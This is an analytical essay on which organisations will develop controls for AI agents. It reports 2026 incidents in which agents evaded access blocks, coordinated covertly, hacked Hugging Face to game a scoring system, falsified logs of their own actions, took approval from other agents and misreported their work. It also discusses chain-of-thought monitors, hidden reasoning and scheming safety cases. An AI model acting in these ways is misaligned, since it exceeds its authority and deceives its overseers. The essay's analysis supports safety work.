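Misuse can be even harder to spot from inside one firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are difficult to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a single team that writes usage policy, influences training, enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of attack. A bank's security staff do some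 of the same work, but they cannot pass what they learn straight to the people who train the model. All of this depends on the lab having the records, but many customers in regulated industries do not want it to keep them.

Labs run their newest agents internally before any customer can buy them, and some never go on sale, so for a while only the lab can learn what a new model does wrong.

Finally, deployers have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people. For example, someone who uses a company's account to get help with a biological weapon will mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. Suppose checking an action costs $10, and a wrong action would cost the firm $10,000 and outsiders $10 million. If the firm considers only its own losses, it should pay for the check when the chance of a wrong action is above 0.1%. If it also counted the outsiders' losses, it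 should pay when the chance is above about 0.0001%.

This last argument is weaker than the others, since labs do not bear most of the outsiders' losses either. An accident can drive away a lab's customers, delay its products and attract regulators, so a lab's motive is probably stronger than a small deployer's but still too weak. The law places some duties on model providers, and Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

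### What labs say they do

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' safeguards into five types. The table also shows who else could use each type when the model is closed.

| Family | What labs do | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capabilities | Filter dangerous material out of training data | Nobody |
| Shaping behaviour | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions | Vendors or deployers, if the lab lets them train the model further |
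| Detecting and intervening | Run classifiers on inputs and outputs, and block or report what they flag | Vendors and deployers |
| Controlling access | Verify users, release in stages, limit permissions | Vendors and deployers |
| Supporting others | Share information and defensive tools | Governments and deployers, as users of what labs share |

The Forum acknowledges the limits of these methods. Filtering training data also removes knowledge that doctors and security staff need, and a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless material. Methods that make a model "unlearn" something may be easy to reverse. Adversarial prompts can get past refusals. For these reasons, labs usually combine several methods.

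The Forum's report concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways, rather than on everyday errors such as a missed clause in a contract. The Forum says some of the methods, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may suit companies that build on its members' models, but most of the effort it describes targets rare, catastrophic harms. The report also leaves out organisational security, governance and safety culture, and much of what went wrong in 2026 was in those areas.

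### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI paused its long-running model after several incidents during internal use. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The public project it was working on asked contributors to post to the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model got past a block on outside access and posted there instead. Older safeguards, which approve or reject one action at a time, can miss a problem spread across steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

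OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to do so better. A deployer could have built some version of the monitor, but it could not have trained the model this way.

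OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff connected a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The model most involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

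Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could cheat it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

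Two problems with AI agents matter for control methods in every industry, and neither would be easy to anticipate from the ordinary mistakes of a contract reviewer. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. A law firm's audit log is useful only if the agent cannot alter it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. An approval step therefore has to check who is giving the approval.

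OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but it was not using them in this test. Its products run with system prompts, a harness, safety classifiers and a model that reviews risky actions. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could make a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. It also found that if its chain-of-thought monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

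OpenAI made these measurements itself, after using hindsight to improve its monitors. The hundredfold figure also needs careful interpretation because agents can recruit each other. One agent set up the message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours, so much depends on whether any agent starts such a channel. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one would is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this test, so even a very good safeguard on each agent might leave a serious risk across all of them.

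OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models of roughly this ability or higher use tools. Serious alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It quarantined the weights of the model most involved. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied stronger monitoring and security to the pace at which the company develops new models.

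On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests in an outside company's environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, and Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing. Anthropic admits that in the July cases it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In a later assessment, it said that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

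Anthropic paused some tests and some training, then added a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run them without internet access by default, check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and have a monitor end any run that goes outside those limits. A deployer could use most of these practices with an ordinary agent. Anthropic wrote the list because of its own failures, and other organisations are now using it.

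OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which relays a report by Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission.

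OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in late September that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a stated setting, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments are harder to make for AI models. Under the guidelines, developers would clean up training data, penalise models that exploit their environments, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, which would help with the falsified records. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use the finished model. In principle,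 a vendor could write a similar argument for a single component, such as a monitor.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and monitoring its models in most settings. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once staff and then customers use the model, OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding system.

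### Which way the record cuts

Labs have a good record of inventing control methods. They encountered agents that recruit each other, falsify transcripts and accept permission from other agents before any hospital or bank reported encountering them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning, and training that rewards a model for stopping, came largely from labs and researchers close to them. The labs also had the resources to respond. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before the July incidents, and few deployers could do the same.

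But much of the response relied on long-standing practices in computer security, such as blocking outbound traffic by default, keeping write-once records and setting clear rules for who can stop a system. Kapoor and Narayanan write that many security practitioners saw the incidents as a failure to take basic precautions. On that reading, labs were late to adopt control methods that others had developed. It seems fairest to credit labs with the parts that require access to the model, and older fields with most of the containment.

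Labs have a bad record as operators. OpenAI had the monitors but did not switch them on for the test. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the first security response in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Anthropic also had a gap in everyday use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

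Outsiders noticed some of the failures first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught, contained and disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest Claude incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This gives some support to the deployer view, since Hugging Face was protecting its own systems and knew what normal activity on them looked like. But Hugging Face is also an AI company with strong engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital would have noticed.

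OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across separate tasks. METR and Redwood also found new vulnerabilities. These findings show that the July fixes were not enough, but also that OpenAI was now looking for flaws and inviting others to do the same. It would take several more rounds of testing to tell whether the defences are improving faster than the models that attack them.

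### Labs inside hospitals, banks and law firms

Labs have been working on the usual objection to this view, that they know too little about particular industries. Anthropic released a product for financial services in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released products for healthcare organisations in January 2026. Both also have tools for lawyers. Both employ "forward-deployed engineers", who work with a customer to fit the system to its needs, as OpenAI's engineers did with John Deere. These engineers can learn what an error costs a bank and who there may approve a payment, then build a similar tool for the next bank. However, labs are likely to send them to their largest customers, and a bank may forbid them to reuse what they learned there.

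The best-documented case of a lab and its customers designing a control method together is Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026. Anthropic had introduced a rule to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse by comparing activity over time and across accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Banks would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts, and some firms have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

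Anthropic says it worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic developed and operates the automated systems that look for signs of serious misuse. These systems send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to see the data.

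Without the customers, Anthropic would have had a method that many of them could not use. But the customers could not have designed the detector themselves, because they lacked the lab's view of misuse across many accounts. The project fits von Hippel's account of how work on a problem moves back and forth between the places where the relevant knowledge is held. The project also weakens one of the lab's advantages, because records that stay in each customer's cloud are harder to compare between customers.

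The customers who took part are not typical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes their contribution as feedback from "a self-selected group of large buyers". A regional hospital will get a design that suits a global bank and may not fit the hospital's needs. The arrangement may spread to other labs, since The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. This suggests that large customers can push labs towards the controls they want without building any themselves.

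### Objections and replies

Critics of the lab view say that even with engineers on site, a lab cannot know enough about each workplace, such as which client's price ceiling is secret. Defenders of labs can accept this and reply that a lab doesn't need such details to train an agent to respect limits, ask when it is unsure and stop when a task is impossible, which are useful habits in every workplace. This reply works well for general methods, but someone still has to set thresholds, playbooks and permissions locally. A model that asks whenever it is unsure will also ask too often in some offices and too rarely in others.

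Labs compete with each other, so they may keep good control methods to themselves. A better monitor could be a selling point, and publishing exactly how a monitor works might help people or models evade it. But a serious accident at one lab brings scrutiny to all of them, which gives rivals a reason to share. There are signs that they are sharing. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic used the details OpenAI published to design the simulations for its experiment on cheating. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. So far labs have mostly shared accounts of failures and broad lists of practices, which give away less than the methods themselves would.

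The hardest objection to answer seems to be that customers cannot check what a lab tells them. Even the independent investigation of the July attack had limits that OpenAI set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The planned fixes were outside their remit, they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from theirs. A bank that relies on OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold improvement has to trust OpenAI without being able to check the claim.

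The investigators had reasonable access within those limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Government institutes also test labs' safeguards, and Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that their work has materially improved its security. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that US agencies issued in October for handling incidents during the training and testing of frontier models. They include confirming that containment works before agents resume, and notifying the government.

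METR wants more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse training data. If labs agreed, customers would still have to trust someone else's judgment, but they could rely on researchers who weren't selling them the model.

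Some insiders doubt that labs have the right habits, even if they have the skills. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn, saying that the companies building AI are not careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks people need to look beyond particular rules or new laws to the companies' culture. His complaint fits the July incident, in which OpenAI had a good method but nobody had made sure it was running.

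### Critics who think ordinary control will fail

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI with improved versions of familiar methods. Others think this approach will stop working as AI systems become more capable. In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI may spread and improve so quickly that earlier technologies are a poor guide.

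Critics in this camp argue that slow adoption by hospitals and banks limits what AI does there, but not what a lab's newest model can do inside the lab. They also argue that market pressure may punish frequent errors, but a model that is reliable on nearly every task could still cause a catastrophe. They add that companies racing each other may accept risks that none would accept without the competition, and that people are already giving AI systems access to email, code and military work, though no one has shown that the controls are adequate.

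If the critics are right, learning from use becomes less dependable, because it requires people to survive their mistakes and correct them. This weakens the deployer view most, since deployers learn almost entirely from use. But labs may not succeed either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe and that people might not survive the first serious failure. They do not expect labs to solve the problem in time, and they want governments to halt development.

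Both sides can cite the July attack. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that AI safety researchers largely treated it as a crisis of alignment, meaning whether models have the right aims, while security practitioners treated it as negligence. They think both are partly right and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies invest enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last.

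Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the July attack early because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, down to noting that an action was probably unauthorised. If models stop recording such things, or learn to leave them out, the monitors will be much less useful, and a deployer who reads only the outputs will see even less. Labs could cause this themselves by training on models' chains of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that it had done so accidentally in a fraction of its runs. OpenAI now measures how readily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before release. A hospital has no way to keep the models it buys monitorable, so if ordinary control depends on that, labs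 will have to do that part of the work even if others do the rest.

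## The case that vendors, standards bodies and auditors will build them

Several organisations usually stand between a lab and a hospital. A vendor sells the product, a cloud company runs it, a professional body tells doctors how to practise, and insurers and auditors judge the hospital's precautions. The argument for these intermediaries is that they see many similar deployers at once, while a lab has little direct contact with each industry and a deployer sees only its own cases. There is good evidence that intermediaries spread and standardise control methods, but weaker evidence that they invent them.

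### How intermediaries could produce methods

A vendor's main advantage is that it has many similar customers. It could pool 100 error-free cases from each of 150 clients to reach the 15,000 that a small law firm cannot gather alone, and build what it learned into the product. Harvey, for example, is a vendor that describes a design for keeping an agent inside one client matter. The confidentiality rules that make this design necessary also limit what Harvey can pool. It might be able to count the errors lawyers corrected, but probably could not collect the contracts.

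Logs and permissions work best on machinery the agent cannot reach, and cloud companies already run that machinery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) collects examples from the companies' documentation. Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties its credentials to the environment where it runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on a separate operating system kernel, so that one agent's failure does not spread to others on the same machine. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products. Google and Tencent also train models, so it is debatable whether to credit these methods to a cloud platform or a lab.

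Standards bodies matter most when an agent acts across several organisations. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, argues that an agent should carry proof of what it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed, instead of passing itself off as its user. A hospital's scheduling agent could then show an outside clinic that it may book a scan but not read patient records. The hospital could not set this up alone, because the clinic has to accept the same proof.

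Professional bodies can require all practitioners to do what some already do. In the mid-1980s, Harvard's teaching hospitals agreed on minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, partly because it accounted for a large share of their malpractice losses. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986, and by 1990 it required pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. An engineer at a Japanese manufacturer had worked out how to build these devices in the early 1970s. A medical society could similarly decide which of an AI agent's outputs a doctor must check, without inventing the agent's controls.

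Auditors apply the same test to many clients, so they have a reason to write it down. Underwriters Laboratories began in the 1890s, when American fire insurers paid an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to test electrical equipment, and it later published safety standards, including one for self-driving vehicles. But some AI auditors already depend on labs for their tools. Anthropic built Petri, in which one AI agent puts a model through simulated situations and other models pick out the worst transcripts for people to read. According to Casper and Mindermann, the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its independent testing.

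Insurers can give deployers a reason to pay for control by lowering their premiums. Suppose a monitoring system costs an insured hospital $30,000 a year and cuts its expected claims from $100,000 to $60,000. If the premium stays the same, the hospital loses $30,000 and the insurer gains $40,000. If the insurer takes $35,000 off the premium, each gains $5,000.

But the insurer has to know that the system works. A system might halve the rate of claims, from one a year per 100 hospitals to one per 200. The insurer would need about 4,700 hospital-years of records with the system, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The insurer will not have those records for a new kind of agent. Casper and Mindermann call methods for pricing agent failures "nascent".

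### Why a lab's safety argument does not carry over

A safety case covers only a stated setting, so its argument may fail if someone uses the system in a different one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) shows how this affects a customer. Over 12 weeks, a team of four took on roles at RobotCorp, a fictional company that wanted to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people.

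DeepMind had already published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its users do not share. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 did not have both. RobotCorp's team tried to reuse this argument as part of its own, as engineers do with the safety documents for a purchased component.

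The main obstacle was that DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could assume that good oversight existed and would work about as well on an AI system as on an employee. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's argument was about control, although DeepMind had presented it as one about the model's inability. They write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".

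The two companies also meant different things by harm. Barrett and colleagues take DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage. RobotCorp's limits were $10 million in losses, no deaths and at most one casualty. Nearly everything a hospital worries about would also cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

The argument had weaknesses even within Google. The model might act faster than its overseers could respond, or might notice that it was being tested and hide its abilities. Barrett had led an earlier review of the same safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

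RobotCorp's team therefore wrote its own argument. It aimed to keep the chance of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. It allowed half of that for malicious people, a quarter for the agent's mistakes and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, for scheming. The team dropped the assumption about human oversight because nobody had measured it. In its place, the team used a quantity it could measure, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks catch at a false alarm rate its developers can tolerate. Every change would go through checks on systems that the agent could not alter. Software would also examine the agent's changes together, in case it had spread something harmful across several of them.

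Barrett and colleagues know of no standard precedent for that last check, so this looks like a deployer inventing a control method. But the deployer was fictional. People with backgrounds such as safety engineering played its staff, and they had not yet gathered evidence that the check works. They asked RobotCorp's management for money to develop the controls and left the decision about using the agent for later.

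The calculation also shows that a customer needs the lab to tell it how often the model is likely to attempt harmful changes. RobotCorp can test its own checks and robots, but it cannot easily find out this rate. Suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in the three months, the code checks miss 1 attempt in 200, and the robot's physical limits fail to prevent harm 1 time in 200. If those failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000, right at the limit. With ten attempts it would be about 1 in 4,000.

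### What suppliers in other industries have to state

Barrett and colleagues want labs to provide a **component safety case**, a safety argument about the model that customers can build into their own. They point to three standards under which suppliers already provide something similar:

| Standard | Where it applies | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | A safety manual explaining how to use the part so that its safety claims hold |
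| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | For a part developed without a particular car in mind, the assumptions about the car that the carmaker must check |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Conditions the railway must meet for the supplier's safety argument to remain valid |

In each case the supplier makes an argument about the part and the buyer makes one about the whole system. This is harder for a general-purpose model. A brake controller does one job, so its supplier can list most of the ways it might fail, but customers use a model for tasks its lab never considered. Labs also replace their models often. RobotCorp therefore tied its argument to one model version, harness and set of permissions. After any update, the agent could propose changes but not add them to the code until it had passed the tests again.

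Suppose a hospital wants to use an agent that drafts medication orders. To reuse the lab's argument, it would need the lab to state:

- the model version, harness and permissions that the argument covers, and which changes would make it invalid
- the oversight that the lab assumes, such as a pharmacist checking every order, and what the hospital must do to provide it
- the smallest harm that the argument rules out, which should be closer to one injured patient than to $1 billion
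- the known ways in which the model can fail or someone can attack it, and how often each is likely to happen
- test results detailed enough for the hospital to work out how capable a misbehaving model its own checks must catch
- any serious objections that the lab has not answered

Most of this list applies Barrett and colleagues' general proposals to a hospital. The items on the size of harm and on unanswered objections come from RobotCorp's difficulties.

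Barrett and colleagues say labs do not currently offer component safety cases. They also expect arguments that a model is unable to cause harm will probably stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no component case based on a model being aligned. That leaves customers to design their own controls and prove they work, which few hospitals could do.

A vendor could write one safety case for all the hospitals that buy its product, and a standards body could set the format. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have already written templates, including a sketch of a safety case based on control, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers have borrowed safety cases from other industries. But for closed models, the lab would still have to supply most of the facts about the model.

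### What a person needs to oversee an agent

Even with a good safety document, a nurse might be unable to judge what she is approving when she clicks "approve." *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines this problem through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary laboratory tasks.

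In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at the agent's steps.

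Passi and Singh argue that users need four things to oversee a system effectively: *knowledge* of what it can do and how it fails, *observation* of its steps and assumptions as well as its results, *control* over matters such as which tools and data it uses, and a means of *intervention* while there is still time to prevent or repair the damage. Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh found that builders usually emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

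Showing users everything does not solve this. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend choosing a few signs that matter. The laboratory's lead researcher, for example, plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong.

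The plot has limits too, because it can look fine when the labels are wrong. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the legs will still alternate in the plot.

Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers should share the work of oversight, because users otherwise take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it. Before adopting a system, deployers should secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. They should also give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop the system.

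This is good evidence of what can go wrong but weaker evidence of who will fix it, because Passi and Singh's fieldwork comes from one laboratory whose team was testing agents. They also give intermediaries a small role, mentioning professional bodies, journals and funders as possible sources of outside requirements. But the leg plot would be useful in any laboratory that studies how flies walk. A company that sells tracking software could build it in, and a journal could ask authors to include it. The method would then have started with a user and spread through intermediaries, much as Harvard's monitoring standards did.

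### How the Singapore report divides the work

Casper and Mindermann's report came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles and says who should do what under each. Developers mostly build the controls, deployers configure them, cloud platforms provide secure places to run agents, and outside evaluators check the results. Five of the principles show the pattern:

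| Principle | Agent developers | Deployers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task | Decide which actions need fresh approval | Cloud platforms provide isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Build the system that issues credentials | Set identity policies and manage credentials | Cloud platforms tie credentials to trusted environments |
| Validated deployment | Build tests and grading methods | Decide how much autonomy to allow | Outside evaluators test agents independently |
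| Interruptibility | Build stop controls outside the agent's reasoning | Set the thresholds for stepping in | Whoever controls the environment reverses the agent's effects |
| Human oversight | Build ways for the agent to pause and ask | Choose when people must review | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent |

Agent developers have something to build under eight of the ten principles. Deployers mostly configure controls, set criteria and thresholds, or run tests. Cloud platforms have listed tasks under four principles, and outside evaluators have them under one.

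This seems to give intermediaries a modest share, but an "agent developer" could be a lab, a vendor or a bank with its own engineers. If vendors build most agents, they will also build most of the control methods. The report also describes who should do the work, not who has done it. Its contributors came mainly from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, so they may have missed methods that hospitals and law firms developed themselves.

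### Where the three positions part

Someone who favours deployers, labs or intermediaries could accept most of that division of labour. They would still disagree about four questions:

| Question | Deployer view | Lab view | Intermediary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do deployers invent methods or only configure them? | Some invent methods, and others copy them | They mostly adjust tools that labs make | They mostly adjust products that vendors make |
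| Does accountability produce new methods? | Yes, because those who answer for mistakes have the most reason to prevent them | It produces demand, which labs meet | It produces demand, which vendors, auditors and insurers meet |
| Who publishes methods, and which do people use? | Deployers use many methods that they never publish | Labs publish many methods and put them into widely used models | Vendors and platforms decide what people use by building it into products |
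| Whom does the law oblige? | Mainly organisations that use AI where mistakes are serious | Mainly companies that train powerful models | Mainly product suppliers, with auditors checking them |

The best evidence on the first question would be a method that began in one hospital or bank and that others adopted, even if a vendor later sold it.

Accountability could lead organisations to develop new control methods, but it could also just lead them to name someone to blame. A bank that makes someone responsible for an agent without giving them the time or authority to stop it has added no control. Testing whether accountability leads to new methods would require comparing organisations that face similar penalties and checking whether their methods differ from what their suppliers offered.

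Whether a control method has been published is a poor guide to whether anyone uses it. OpenAI was not running its own monitors during the Hugging Face attack, and an accounting department might have relied for years on a check that it never described outside the company.

A law can assign responsibility for overseeing an AI system without specifying who develops the methods. A hospital with a legal duty to supervise an agent might design its own method, buy one from a vendor or ask the lab for help. If the law instead required an outside audit, auditors would have a reason to develop tests, but the hospital or its supplier would still have to fix any problems the tests found.

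## Hospitals: do they invent methods or check bought ones?

Hospitals mostly check AI tools that other organisations built, and many check only some of their tools. A few large academic hospitals have also developed their own methods for testing, reviewing and monitoring AI. Hospitals have used software to predict patients' risks for decades, so they have had longer than most deployers to learn what goes wrong. The best-documented failure involves a tool from Epic Systems, whose electronic record software more than half of American hospitals use.

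### How Epic's sepsis tool failed

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says Epic settled on 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders.

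Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient visits, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* reports that the visits came from three hospital systems between 2013 and 2015, and that nobody published an independent test until University of Michigan researchers did in 2021.

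Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 50%. On nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan, researchers measured 63%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alerts were right, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

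The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's lower accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which staff use differently from one hospital to another. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic had chosen a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but had not made an error in its analysis.

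The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, in which the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were made. It was 87% when the researchers counted every score from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Antibiotic orders are the most likely way those suspicions reached the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the first version's probable faults.

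A made-up example shows how much a leak like this can inflate a model's score. Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. A model that gave patients with an order a 1 and everyone else a 0 would have an area under the curve of 85%, counting ties as half, but it would never warn doctors about anything they did not already suspect.

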